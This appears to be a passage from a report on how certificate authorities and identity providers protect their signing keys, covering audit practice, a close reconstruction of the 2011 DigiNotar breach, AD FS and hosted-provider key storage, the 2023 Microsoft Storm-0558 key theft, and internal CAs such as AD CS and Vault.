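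At the same meeting, the browser makers' shared database project presented a rule that would have made auditors disclose their sampling methods. Crawford objected that CAs' records vary too much and that auditors might be unable to confirm the total from which they sampled. The project agreed to drop the rule until it could be better defined. He may well be right, but an outsider who doesn't know the sample size cannot do even the simple calculation above about safe openings.

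Passing audits did not keep Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom or Netlock out of trouble, and DigiNotar held certificates of compliance when its intruder arrived.

Still, "audit finding" was the largest category in Wilson's count, so auditors do find problems that CAs then have to report publicly. Those findings may often be minor, but an auditor who only collected signatures would not produce 19 of them. Audits are hardest to replace for key custody because, although anyone can check a published certificate, it takes access to the building to count the cards, read the safe log and compare both with the script. Knowing that an auditor will visit also gives staff a reason to keep the log for the rest of the year.

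As the critics say, outsiders can learn little from a short opinion letter, but CAs still need the auditor's visit. For audit periods beginning on or after 1 July 2027, Mozilla will require website CAs on its list to obtain a second, confidential document called a Detailed Controls Report. It must describe each control, how the auditor tested it and what the auditor found, and Mozilla can demand a copy within 30 days. In response to the draft requirement, Aaron Gable feared that audit costs would rise substantially, but he expected more detailed audits to benefit the whole industry.

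### When a company relies on its own keys

No browser maker has authority over a company's internal CA, and the employees who run its root usually work for the same managers as the employees who depend on it. If an auditor finds that one person can use the root key alone, the company can choose not to fix the problem.

CertiPath shows that the WebTrust scheme can work outside the browser world, but the scheme still needs outside parties who care about the audit. CertiPath has an agreement with the authority that governs the US government's certificate system, and BDO included that agreement in the audit. Because CertiPath's business is to let other organisations trust one another's certificates, it has a strong reason to show them a report, but a company that only signs in its own staff does not.

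The CertiPath report is also relevant to companies that outsource part of their identity system. BDO examined two assertions, because CertiPath pays DigiCert to operate much of its CA. Only DigiCert's assertion lists key generation, storage, backup, recovery and destruction. Someone who read only CertiPath's long list of controls could easily miss that DigiCert had custody of the keys. BDO dated its opinion 4 March 2025, about six months after the audit period ended. That would have been three months late for a public website CA, but the browser rules did not apply to CertiPath.

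For an organisation that is its own relying party, an audit can still serve three purposes. It can give directors information that does not come from the team that holds the keys. It can deter insiders, who have to expect questions from someone outside the management chain. And if customers, insurers or a government later ask how the company protects its identity roots, a period audit provides evidence that the company cannot create after the fact. The first two purposes do not require a published seal and may not require an outside firm. CPA Canada offers its criteria to private CAs as a benchmark for self-assessment, and a capable internal audit department could use them. Deterring insiders would be harder for that department, because a senior executive who wanted to misuse a key might also control its budget.

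Schellman reports that many private CAs it sees are understaffed and lack the policies and separation of duties that such sensitive work needs. The firm sells audits to such companies, so its account may be biased, but it is consistent with the lack of outside pressure on private CAs. At the CA/Browser Forum's March 2026 meeting, two members supported the idea of voluntary guidelines for private CAs, but the discussion produced no proposal.

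A Detailed Controls Report would suit a private company better than the short opinion that the public sees. Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Guidance* suggests recording, for each requirement, the risk, the control, its owner, how often it operates, the evidence it produces, the auditor's test and the result. For an internal root with a 3 of 5 quorum, the evidence might be signed scripts and safe logs. To check that the quorum is enforced and not just written in a policy, the auditor could count the cards, compare the logs with the building's door records, and watch two keyholders try to activate the HSM without a third, which should fail.

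The company also needs an enforcer to take the place of the browser maker. It could authorize someone outside the identity team, perhaps a committee of the board, to order a key out of service by a fixed date if serious findings remain open. The order would have to reach the people who control the relying parties, such as the administrators who install trusted roots on laptops and the owners of the most sensitive applications. They would need to have rehearsed the change, since an internal root rarely has the public timestamps Chrome uses or an easy way to accept old certificates while rejecting new ones.

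The company should check the scope of any WebTrust report. Crawford and Dubko describe WebTrust as suitable for any use of certificates, but a token-signing key normally signs no certificates. An audit of the internal CA can therefore find no problems without covering the token-signing key, which controls employees' access to email, source code and payroll. The company would have to ask the auditor to examine that key separately, along with the administrator accounts that can replace it.

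## The DigiNotar collapse, practice by practice

In the summer of 2011, the Dutch CA DigiNotar kept its private keys in HSMs, in a room that staff entered through a hand scanner and interlocking doors. Two people had to approve each certificate request, and an auditor had certified that the company met European standards. An intruder still got DigiNotar's equipment to sign hundreds of false certificates, and about three months after the break-in the company was bankrupt. The Dutch state commissioned an unusually detailed investigation, so we can see what each practice contributed.

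### From break-in to bankruptcy

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. Besides website certificates, it issued "qualified" certificates, for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for Dutch government services such as vehicle registration. Investigators at the Dutch security company Fox-IT reconstructed the intrusion in their final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

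The intruder entered on 17 June 2011 through web servers that ran outdated software, and on 1 July reached the part of the network that held the CA servers. The intruder first tried to create certificates the next day and succeeded on Sunday, 10 July, obtaining 283 false certificates, several of them valid for any Google site. Batches of 124 followed on 18 and 20 July, though DigiNotar described the second as a copy of the first. The three batches total 531 known false certificates. *Analysis of 'Operation Black Tulip'*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes false certificates for hundreds of websites, but Fox-IT found only 46 different domain names, many of them repeated across certificates.

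DigiNotar had a routine test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its back-office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff got it running again on 19 July, it immediately showed certificates that nobody had ordered. By 27 July the company had revoked 332 of them. At the end of the month it believed it had contained the intrusion, and it made no public announcement.

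The company had missed a Google certificate issued on the first Sunday, because the CA software no longer had a record of it. From 4 August somebody used that certificate to pose as Google to internet users in Iran, which would have exposed their passwords and email. Many browsers checked the certificate with DigiNotar's online status service. But the service returned "good" for any serial number that DigiNotar had not revoked, even one missing from its records, as the technical standard then prescribed.

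Requests about this certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses before DigiNotar revoked it. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since people can share an address or use several. In their summary, Hoogstraaten and colleagues place 95% of the addresses in Iran, but in their detailed count, 95% is Iran's share of the requests. They found only about 6,000 addresses elsewhere, which would put Iran's share of the addresses nearer 98%. Many of the addresses outside Iran belonged to relays that people use to disguise their location.

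The public learned of the problem on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning he had seen in Chrome. Google had built an extra check for its own certificates into the browser, so Chrome rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. Its software had no record of the certificate, so staff had to create a second one with the same serial number and revoke that.

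The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most of the browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same. *Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener* (2011), a decision by the Dutch telecommunications regulator OPTA, ended the company's registration as a provider of qualified certificates from noon on 14 September. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

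### The HSMs signed what they received

Fox-IT does not report that the intruder stole a private key from DigiNotar's HSMs. The intruder did not need to steal one, because anyone who controlled a CA server could send signing requests to an HSM.

The investigators could not check the HSMs' logs because DigiNotar had left them on the devices, which deleted them whenever someone switched the power off. The manufacturer recommended sending the logs to a separate server. Some of the files that the servers used to communicate with the HSMs had suspicious dates. Their contents matched the manufacturer's originals, though the intruder could have altered the files and later restored them.

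DigiNotar's liquidator later complained in court that Fox-IT's first report had made the company look worse by not mentioning its HSMs. Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), the district court in Rotterdam, replied that DigiNotar had used them incorrectly, which allowed the intruder to bypass their protection. That criticism is fair for the keys that did not need to be active, but less fair for the keys that signed website certificates every day, because even a well-run CA has to let a server use those.

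The two-person rule failed for a similar reason. After two people had approved a request, an employee passed it to a CA server, which signed it automatically. The approvals were entries in a database, and the HSM did not require them before signing, so an intruder on the CA server could get certificates signed without them. For unusual certificates, an operator needed a smartcard, a colleague to open the secured room and another person to verify the request, but these controls also restricted only people who physically entered the room.

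### Keys that were always active

To activate a key, an authorised employee inserted a smartcard into the HSM and entered a PIN. Hoogstraaten and colleagues mention no quorum. They also leave open whether one card could activate several keys, and whether the system could restart and activate keys with nobody present.

The investigators did find evidence that many keys had been active. The CA software regularly signed revocation lists automatically, and it could sign a list only with an active key, so they searched each server's logs for these lists. The table combines the investigators' counts. An unexplained serial number is one they could not match to any certificate, which may indicate another forgery, a software error or an abandoned request.

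| Server | Main use | Keys in the HSM | CAs that signed lists automatically | Known false certificates | Unexplained serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Websites and public services | 10 | 10 | 446 | 203 |
| Relation | Large customers | 15 | 8 | 85 | 0 |
| Qualified | Legal signatures and government | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Root | DigiNotar's roots and a ministry | 11 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Nova | Dutch Bar Association | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
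| Taxi | Registration of taxi drivers | 17 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Test | Testing | 43 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| CCV | Card payments in shops | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The six CAs on the root server's list include DigiNotar Root CA, which browsers trusted, and its successor, DigiNotar Root CA G2. DigiNotar had therefore left its most important keys active on a server that the intruder controlled, apparently so that software could sign routine revocation lists. An HSM that signs revocation lists for a server will usually sign certificates for it too.

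Today's rule requires a person to command a root key's signatures, but it does not cover signatures on revocation lists, so it would not clearly forbid this arrangement. A CA could follow the rule in its own software and still leave the root key active, where an intruder could use it by bypassing that software.

Nobody knows whether the intruder used the root keys. The investigators found traces of experiments on the root server in the early hours of 2 July, and the seven unexplained serial numbers, but no certificate that was clearly false. The worst outcome would have been a certificate for a new subordinate CA, which would have let its holder issue certificates to others. Of the 531 false certificates, 187 had "Root CA" in their names, but none of the 333 that the investigators recovered had the field that allows this.

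### A secure room with a network connection

DigiNotar tightly controlled physical access to its CA servers. An employee needed one electronic card for the outer room, another for the interlocking doors, and then a hand scan and a PIN. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), called the servers "physically very securely placed", but found strong indications that staff could reach them from the company's management network.

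DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, and a firewall blocked direct connections from the internet to the segment that held the CA servers. But the firewall had 156 rules, including several exceptions for traffic between segments, and the intruder got through by relaying connections from one DigiNotar computer to another. The root server was in the same segment as the servers that issued certificates every day.

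All the CA servers in that segment also belonged to a single Windows domain, a group of computers that share administrators. The intruder obtained the domain administrator's rights, which gave control of every CA server. Fox-IT concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight, although its list of affected machines includes only six. The password was weak, but a strong one would not have fixed the design, because taking over that account by any other means would still have given control of all eight servers.

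DigiNotar kept its root server behind physical barriers, but the intruder could reach it over the network. If the company had kept the server switched off in the same room, the intruder would have had to get past the hand scanner to reach it. The investigators recommended that CAs air-gap vital systems as much as possible.

A well-protected root would not have made the keys below it safe. DigiNotar's government certificates came from a subordinate CA under a root that belonged to the Dutch state. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a member quoted an official's reassurance from 31 August that the main key was in a vault and not at DigiNotar. Even if that was true, the subordinate key was at DigiNotar, on a server that the intruder had entered two months before the official spoke. The state could use its root only to repair the damage afterwards.

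### The smartcard in the vault

The intruder also took over the server that managed certificates for CCV, a company that handles card payments in shops. The server was in the same network segment and domain as the others, and the intruder had installed a password-cracking tool on it. Yet CCV's keys were the only keys for which Fox-IT ruled out abuse. According to DigiNotar, the smartcard that activated CCV's keys had been in a vault throughout the intrusion.

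For every other CA, the investigators had little evidence to rule out that the intruder had been able to use its key. The CA software kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and somebody had deleted or changed records there. The log on the server for qualified certificates had a gap of about eight hours on 2 July. Suspicious entries could still suggest misuse, but their absence could not rule it out. Evidence that a key had been inactive throughout the intrusion would have ruled it out, because the HSM could sign only with an active key, but DigiNotar had no record of when anyone had inserted or removed the other cards.

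Certificates issued before the break-in also came into doubt. The intruder could choose a certificate's contents, including its dates, and the CA software may have been able to reuse an existing serial number. A forgery from July 2011 could therefore look like a genuine certificate from 2009 with only the public key changed, so distrusting everything dated after 17 June would not have been enough.

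The eight servers' databases held about 124,000 certificates, including many that had expired and about 3,000 for testing. Fox-IT identified 531 forgeries, but concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers except the 36 in CCV's database.

The taxi server is the closest comparison to CCV's. It also signed no automatic revocation lists, and its log showed no activity from 16 June to 11 July. But DigiNotar could not say where the smartcards had been, and investigators found 24 unexplained serial numbers on the server. If a reliable record had shown that the cards were locked away throughout, those numbers could not have belonged to forged certificates, and a software error would have been the likely explanation.

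Better records would have helped only where a key was inactive. For the ten keys on the public server, an accurate record would have confirmed that they were available to the intruder. Better records might have helped with the keys whose CAs signed no automatic lists. If each list in the table came from one key, there were 29 of these outside the test and CCV servers: 17 for taxis, seven for large customers and five on the root server. Some were probably active at some point during the five weeks, but an entry showing that a card was out of the vault for one hour on 6 July would still have reduced the period in doubt from five weeks to one hour.

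The evidence for CCV was not especially strong. It consisted of DigiNotar's own statement, supported by the lack of automatic lists and a log that the intruder could have edited. It also depends on nobody being able to activate the key without the card, which the investigators had not fully established. A paper register at the vault, with times and two signatures for each removal, would have been much better evidence, and the intruder could not have changed it over the network. Public CAs usually keep such registers to deter theft, but an organisation can also use them after a break-in to determine which keys remain safe to use.

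### The cost of not knowing

OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration because nobody could rule out that the intruder had forged qualified certificates, or guarantee that this would not happen later. The liquidator argued that the logs on the relevant server were intact and that its two unexplained serial numbers probably had an innocent cause. Rechtbank Rotterdam answered that the intruder could have replaced the logs with older copies, and that secure central logging could have prevented this doubt.

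Much of the disruption fell on Dutch institutions. A government letter to the Tweede Kamer reported that the bar association had gone back to exchanging paper with the courts and that a few municipalities had trouble with their online services. Some organisations delayed a Microsoft update that would have made their computers reject DigiNotar certificates. They chose to risk accepting forged certificates so that their systems would keep running while they replaced their own DigiNotar certificates.

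Notaries and bailiffs used qualified certificates to register deeds, and their professional bodies went to court to delay the revocation. They lost on 27 September. Until then, according to a later Tweede Kamer document, the notaries and bailiffs relied on an emergency procedure. Each day the land registry sent every office a list of the filings made with that office's certificates, so that the office could spot any it had not made. This sensible stopgap could not prevent forged filings, but it gave the offices, which were best able to recognise them, a record that DigiNotar's intruder did not control.

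### What the auditors had certified

DigiNotar had two kinds of assurance from PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). One was a WebTrust opinion, the *Independent Auditors' Report* (de Bruijn, 2008). It covered the period from 14 May 2007 to 17 November 2008 and only extended validation certificates, for which a CA checks the customer's identity more thoroughly. PwC found that DigiNotar had left a required field out of these certificates. It otherwise accepted management's assertion, including the claim that DigiNotar had effective controls over the integrity of keys. The period ended 31 months before the break-in, so the opinion does not cover DigiNotar's controls in 2011.

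The other audit was current. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified on 1 November 2010 that DigiNotar's certificate-issuing system complied with two ETSI standards, one for qualified certificates and one for other kinds, including extended validation certificates. The certification was valid for three years, subject to yearly surveillance audits. Kathleen Wilson (2011), who maintained Mozilla's records of CA audits, confirmed after the collapse that Mozilla had counted it as the current audit for both ordinary and extended validation certificates. The break-in came less than eight months after the certification. The intruder obtained 98 of the 531 false certificates from DigiNotar's extended validation CA, so the older report's narrow scope cannot explain everything.

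OPTA supervised only qualified certificates, which the law regulated much more strictly than website certificates (Frantzen, 2011, *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*). In *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), OPTA rejected the liquidator's objections. It found that DigiNotar had put all its CA servers in one domain behind a weak password, had no antivirus software on them and had no secure central logging. It concluded that DigiNotar had broken the legal requirements for secure systems and for adequate measures against forgery. OPTA said it would have found the secure systems requirement broken even without a break-in.

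The liquidator replied that the auditors had never objected to the single domain or the missing central log. OPTA answered that an auditor's silence about a measure does not prove that the measure meets the standard. Rechtbank Rotterdam agreed in 2013 that the single domain broke an access-restriction clause of the ETSI standard. It also noted that the liquidator's own expert supported Fox-IT's main conclusions.

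It remains unclear why PwC certified such a system. The auditors may have missed the shared domain, or seen it and considered it acceptable, or DigiNotar may have changed its network afterwards. A detailed public account of their tests would probably have answered the question, but the certificate is one page long and lists standards, services and policy documents. Dutch law presumed that a company with a valid certificate complied.

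PwC withdrew DigiNotar's right to use the certificate of compliance on 21 September 2011, the day after the bankruptcy. According to the court, PwC gave the bankruptcy as its reason. The certificate had remained valid for a week after the regulator struck DigiNotar off.

### What better ceremonies would have changed

Stricter key ceremonies would probably not have protected people in Iran. The key that signed the false Google certificate belonged to an issuing CA that had to sign certificates every day, and the intruder used the key without removing it from DigiNotar's systems.

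| Change at DigiNotar | Would it have prevented the false Google certificate? | What else would it have changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at key generation | No | Probably nothing, since the intruder did not rely on a weak or copied key |
| A quorum to activate issuing keys | No, if the keys then stayed active | An intruder could not have reactivated a key alone after a restart |
| Removing issuing cards at weekends | Only until Monday | The intruder could not have obtained the 283 certificates of Sunday 10 July that day |
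| A root kept offline | No | The root keys would have stayed out of reach |
| A register of every smartcard | No | Investigators might have cleared more keys |
| Logs on a separate, protected server | Not by itself | DigiNotar could have found the certificate in July |

The weekend rule would have taken little effort to follow, but it would have delayed the intruder only briefly. The intruder obtained the later batches on a Monday afternoon and a Wednesday morning, so a key active only during office hours would have been enough to issue them. The rule would still have given staff a better chance of noticing, especially if the daily test had been working.

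Separate logs would have helped the victims most. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July, 16 days before the mass interception began. With a complete list of what its servers had signed, it could have revoked the Google certificate along with the other 332. An attacker who controls a network can sometimes weaken revocation by blocking the browser's request to the status service, but in this case hundreds of thousands of requests got through, and DigiNotar could have answered them with "revoked".

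An offline root would mainly have helped DigiNotar and its customers. Fox-IT traced the known forgeries to six subordinate CAs. With its root intact, DigiNotar could have replaced them itself. This probably would not have saved the company, because it had kept quiet about the intrusion for 40 days. Browser makers have since dropped other CAs over their conduct, even with no sign of a stolen key.

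### The rules that followed

The CA/Browser Forum adopted its first Baseline Requirements two months after the bankruptcy, but members had been drafting them since before the break-in. Its first network security rules, adopted in August 2012, respond more directly to the faults at DigiNotar. They included the rule on offline or air-gapped roots that the Forum has since weakened. The group responsible for those rules was still consulting the case in October 2017, when Ben Wilson, then at DigiCert, sent its members Fox-IT's final report (Wilson, 2017, *Black Tulip Report on DigiNotar*).

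Since August 2013, the Forum's Baseline Requirements have also forbidden the status services of most public website CAs from returning "good" for a serial number that the CA has not used. DigiNotar had already made that change on 1 September 2011, on Fox-IT's advice, when it began reporting every serial number missing from its records as revoked. This blocked forged certificates that nobody had found yet, at least in browsers that checked certificate status.

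Governments drew lessons about disclosure and their own dependence on CAs. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* examined how the government managed the security of its digital communication with citizens and called for strong improvement. A 2014 EU regulation required providers of certificates and similar services to report significant breaches to their supervisor within 24 hours.

The most useful change for website certificates was the introduction of public certificate logs, which Google engineers began to develop after the attack. Anyone can search these logs, and Chrome has required new website certificates to appear in them since 2018. A domain owner who watches the logs can therefore find a certificate even if an intruder has deleted it from the CA's database. Browsers do not require logging for certificates from companies' internal CAs or for sign-in tokens, so an organisation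 that wants an independent record of those has to keep it itself.

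## How companies hold their identity-provider keys

A company that installs Microsoft's identity server with the default settings has neither an HSM nor a current certificate from an outside auditor for its token-signing key, while DigiNotar had both for its issuing keys. Companies that rent their sign-on service from a large provider usually get better hardware, but they know little about how the provider's staff handle it. Storage varies the most among internal CAs, which keep their keys in anything from a file on an ordinary server to equipment good enough for a public CA.

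### A self-run identity server

The SolarWinds attackers forged tokens with keys from Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), which companies run on their own servers. Setting up AD FS involves no key ceremony. By default, it generates its own token-signing key, puts it in a self-signed certificate that lasts a year, and creates a replacement about three weeks before the certificate expires. It stores the encrypted private key in its configuration database and the key that decrypts it in Active Directory, the company's central directory of accounts and computers.

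An administrator can supply a certificate instead of using the AD FS default. According to Microsoft's *Token-Signing Certificates*, the account that runs AD FS must then have access to the private key in the local computer's personal store. Either way, the server reads the key into memory, so an intruder who takes over that account can usually copy it. Free tools have automated the theft of the default kind of key since 2019.

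One employee can also copy the key during routine maintenance. Microsoft advises companies to back up their token-signing certificates, because losing one can disrupt sign-ins, and explains how to install one from an exported file, which anyone in the server's local Administrators group can do. A public CA needs at least two people in a secured environment to back up or restore a key, while an AD FS administrator can do it alone and keep a file that lets its holder sign tokens for anyone in the company. Microsoft's *Best practices for securing Active Directory Federation Services* warns against storing these certificates on a network share, presumably because some companies have done so.

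The same guide recommends attaching an HSM, and Microsoft "highly" recommends one in its instructions for replacing AD FS certificates in an emergency. But AD FS works without an HSM, and companies that want one have to buy it separately. Thales' *Microsoft AD FS* describes how Thales HSMs keep the token-signing key off the server. It calls the hardware FIPS 140-2 certified, so a buyer should now ask whether the model also has a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

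Entrust documents a FIPS 140 Level 3 configuration for AD FS and lets the owner require a quorum of smartcards. If the quorum is two or more, staff have to load the key with a special tool before AD FS can start. A key that only the HSM protects needs no cards, so a company that wants its servers to restart unattended will probably do without the quorum.

A company that keeps its AD FS keys in an HSM has to create each new key and certificate by hand, because AD FS can replace keys automatically only when it generates them itself in software. In *Best practices*, Microsoft recommends setting a calendar reminder, because an expired certificate stops people from signing in. The HSM makes the key much harder to copy, but if somebody ignores the reminder or issues a ten-year certificate to avoid it, a copied or misused key stays useful for longer.

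AD FS can log each token it issues if an administrator turns on auditing. Windows can also record who read the decryption key in Active Directory, but only if someone configures it to. Neither log would show a thief using a stolen copy of a key. No outside body examines these arrangements unless the company hires one.

Replacing a stolen key can cause an outage while other systems switch to the new certificate. In *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) instructs companies to confirm that every partner has the new certificate and to send it manually to any partner that cannot fetch it. Administrators normally replace the key twice in quick succession, because AD FS keeps the previous key as a spare after the first replacement.

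Other self-run servers have similar gaps. Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server, generates its signing keys and by default stores them in its database. Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, compared Keycloak with NIST's draft guidance in January and found that automatic key rotation was still a request in the developers' backlog.

### Hosted identity providers

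Okta, Google and Microsoft's Entra ID generate their own token-signing keys and do not let customers export them. A customer's administrator therefore cannot keep a copy of the key in a backup file, which is a considerable improvement on AD FS. All three also replace the keys for OpenID Connect, the newer sign-on protocol, without any action by the customer.

Identity providers treat SAML, the older protocol, differently. The provider generates a signing certificate for the customer's applications, and an administrator decides when to replace it. These certificates have long default lifetimes, and the providers keep logs of administrators' changes for much less time.

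| Provider | Default life of a SAML signing certificate | How long the provider keeps the customer's administrator logs |
|---|---|---|
| Entra ID | 3 years | 30 days with a premium licence, 7 days without |
| Google | 5 years | 6 months |
| Okta | 10 years | 90 days |

A customer can replace the certificate sooner, but someone then has to update every application that pinned the old one, so many probably wait. Customers can also copy the logs to their own systems. An Entra customer that doesn't may find in June that it has no record of who added a certificate in March. By contrast, a public CA must keep its key-generation records for at least two years after it destroys the key.

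Entra also lets an administrator upload a SAML certificate with its private key. A company may do this to keep using the same certificate after moving from another system. But at least one copy of the key has then existed outside Entra, and Entra's settings don't show how many others exist.

The customer's main risk comes from administrators who can change what the service trusts. Entra and Google both offer something close to multi-person control over these administrators. Entra can require a colleague's approval before someone uses a powerful administrator role, and Google can require a second administrator to approve certain sensitive changes. Customers have to turn these features on, and the features do not restrict the provider's own staff.

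All three large providers obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accounting firm tests a company's security controls over several months. Customers can usually read the full report only under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor tests the controls that the provider lists, so a customer needs to check that the list includes one specifically for token-signing keys, just as a reader of the CertiPath reports had to check which company held the keys.

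### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

The best public evidence on how a hosted provider kept its keys comes from a report on a failure, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, questioned Microsoft and 19 other organisations and people.

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft key from 2016 to sign its own tokens. With these tokens, it read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and entered 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several sources link the group to the Chinese government.

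That key was supposed to sign tokens only for consumer accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had published the keys for its consumer and business systems in one list, but it had not adequately updated the software that applications used to tell the two kinds of key apart. Some applications, including email, therefore accepted the consumer key for business accounts. The Board concluded that this flaw let anyone with the key get into essentially any Exchange Online account.

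Microsoft had planned to retire its 2016 consumer key in March 2021. By then its business system replaced keys automatically, but staff still replaced the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After a manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys. It had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams that a key was too old, and the 2016 key still worked two years later.

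The decision is understandable, since the outage had already happened while theft was only a possibility. But it shows why a company should rehearse key replacement until it is routine. If changing a key can bring down sign-ins, people will put it off, and they will be slow to do it even in an emergency.

The theft came to light because the State Department, not Microsoft, noticed unusual access to the department's email on 15 June. The next day, the department received alerts from a rule its own staff had written, which relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised devices, and did not establish until 26 June that they were making their own tokens. It dated the first access to 15 May using logs that it normally kept for 30 days, but the Board heard that the access may have begun earlier.

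How the group got the key remains unknown. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key while creating it. A witnessed ceremony in 2016, with a signed script and a video, is one of the few things that could have confirmed or ruled out that hypothesis seven years later.

In September 2023 Microsoft published a different explanation, which it considered the most probable. It wrote that a crashing system had saved the key in a crash dump, a file with a copy of the computer's memory, and that the group had later found the file. Microsoft told the Board in November that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct its post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

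Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, after compromising the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft believes this intrusion was connected to the key theft, mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the group, but it gave the Board no specific evidence. If Microsoft is right, retiring the key on schedule would have made the stolen copy useless. Under a 90-day limit, Microsoft would have replaced the key about 28 times before the group used it. It is also unknown whether the group took other keys.

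The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had redesigned its identity system after Chinese hackers broke into the company in 2009. Google came to rely as far as possible on stateful validation, which checks tokens against a database of those issued. The Board's review examined only large providers, so it is less useful as a guide to ordinary companies, and at least Microsoft has since replaced the arrangements it describes.

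### Microsoft's repairs

In September 2024, Microsoft announced that Entra ID and its consumer account system now generated and stored their access token signing keys in HSMs and rotated them automatically. It used Azure Managed HSM, which it also sells to customers. In April 2025, Microsoft reported that it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which keep the host computer from reading their memory, and had begun moving Entra's signing service. According to the latest report on Microsoft's progress page, about 95% of Entra's signing machines had moved by November 2025.

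| What went wrong by 2023 | Repair | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief obtained a usable copy of a key | Keys in HSMs, signing in confidential virtual machines | About 95% of Entra's signing machines moved |
| Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, then stopped | Automatic rotation | In place since September 2024 |
| Applications accepted a consumer key for business accounts | A standard software library for checking tokens | Checks more than 94% of Entra tokens within Microsoft, up from 90% in April |
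| One key opened almost any mailbox | Narrower scope for each key | In place for "many key types" |
| Applications accepted tokens that Microsoft had not issued | Checks against a record of issued tokens | "High coverage for critical tokens" |

Rotating keys automatically inside an HSM makes them harder to copy and avoids relying on people who are reluctant to replace them. AD FS customers who buy an HSM have to give up automatic rotation. Microsoft's narrower keys may turn out to be just as valuable as combining the two protections, since a thief who steals one would reach far fewer accounts.

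The percentages are harder to judge. If the remaining 5% of signing machines can request signatures from the same keys as the others, an intruder needs to find only one of them. The same is true of the 6% of tokens that the standard library does not check. Microsoft has not said whether these exceptions are obscure test systems or something important. All the figures come from Microsoft, and the US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, before they could return to check them.

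The announcement also covers only access tokens. Microsoft's progress reports do not mention the SAML certificates that Entra creates for individual applications, so a company whose payroll system uses SAML should ask where the certificate's private key is stored.

Microsoft's reports do not describe a key ceremony or say how many of its staff must act together. Azure's Managed HSM service does require a quorum to recover an HSM. Before using a new one, a customer must supply at least three public keys, and the service encrypts the HSM's recovery file so that a chosen number of key holders, at least two, must cooperate to decrypt it. If Entra's own HSMs follow the same rule, recovering them requires more than one employee. Signing would still not require more than one person, and changing the software on the signing machines might not either.

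In April 2025 Microsoft wrote that the improvements mitigate the methods it "suspects" the group used, so it apparently still did not know how it had lost the key.

### Internal CAs for devices and workloads

Microsoft's Active Directory Certificate Services (AD CS) runs many of the internal CAs that issue certificates to staff and laptops. Its setup wizard generates the CA's key and stores it in software on the server unless an administrator chooses an HSM. An administrator working alone can use a built-in wizard to copy a software key to a password-protected file. As with AD FS, a thief who controls the server can copy the key without the wizard.

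AD CS records every certificate it issues in a database, but its more detailed security auditing is off by default. If a thief signs a certificate elsewhere with a stolen key, the database has no record of it. DigiNotar had a similar gap because its software had lost its record of the false Google certificate. A company can search for unknown certificates on the systems that accept them, if those systems record the certificates they receive.

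Companies can also rent an internal CA. Amazon's AWS Private CA generates the key in a validated HSM and offers no way to export it. It records requests in the customer's Amazon activity log, and if an administrator deletes a CA, the customer has 7 to 30 days to restore it. The hardware is better than most companies would buy, and the service requires no smartcards. However, any account with the right permission can use the CA to sign from anywhere. The customer can disable a root between uses but cannot switch off the equipment and lock it in a safe. The customer also cannot move the key to another supplier, so leaving Amazon means building a new root.

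Microsoft's Cloud PKI, which issues certificates to the phones and laptops a company manages, keeps CA keys in HSMs for paying customers and in software during a free trial. A company that started with a trial should check where its CA's key is kept.

The CAs that certify workloads have usually been built by software engineers, whose habits differ from those of CA operators. HashiCorp's Vault, a common tool for storing secrets, can run a CA and offers three ways to create its key. Vault can keep the key in its own encrypted storage, return a copy to the person who requested it, or, in the paid edition, use an HSM. Keeping the key in Vault is much safer than returning a copy, but changing one word in a command switches between the two.

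Vault is also the only common corporate tool that has a quorum by default. When a company initialises it, Vault uses Shamir's method to split the secret that unlocks its storage into five shares, three of which are needed to recover the secret. Three people must cooperate to start Vault after a shutdown. Many companies find this inconvenient and let a cloud service unlock Vault automatically. Even when people hold the shares, the quorum applies only at start-up, as with an online HSM.

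SPIRE, the workload identity software, generates its own signing keys every day or so. The company can keep them in a file on disk, in memory only, or in a cloud provider's key service. A witnessed ceremony would not be useful for keys that are replaced this often. The upstream key that certifies SPIRE's keys lasts longer, and its owner has to decide how to protect it.

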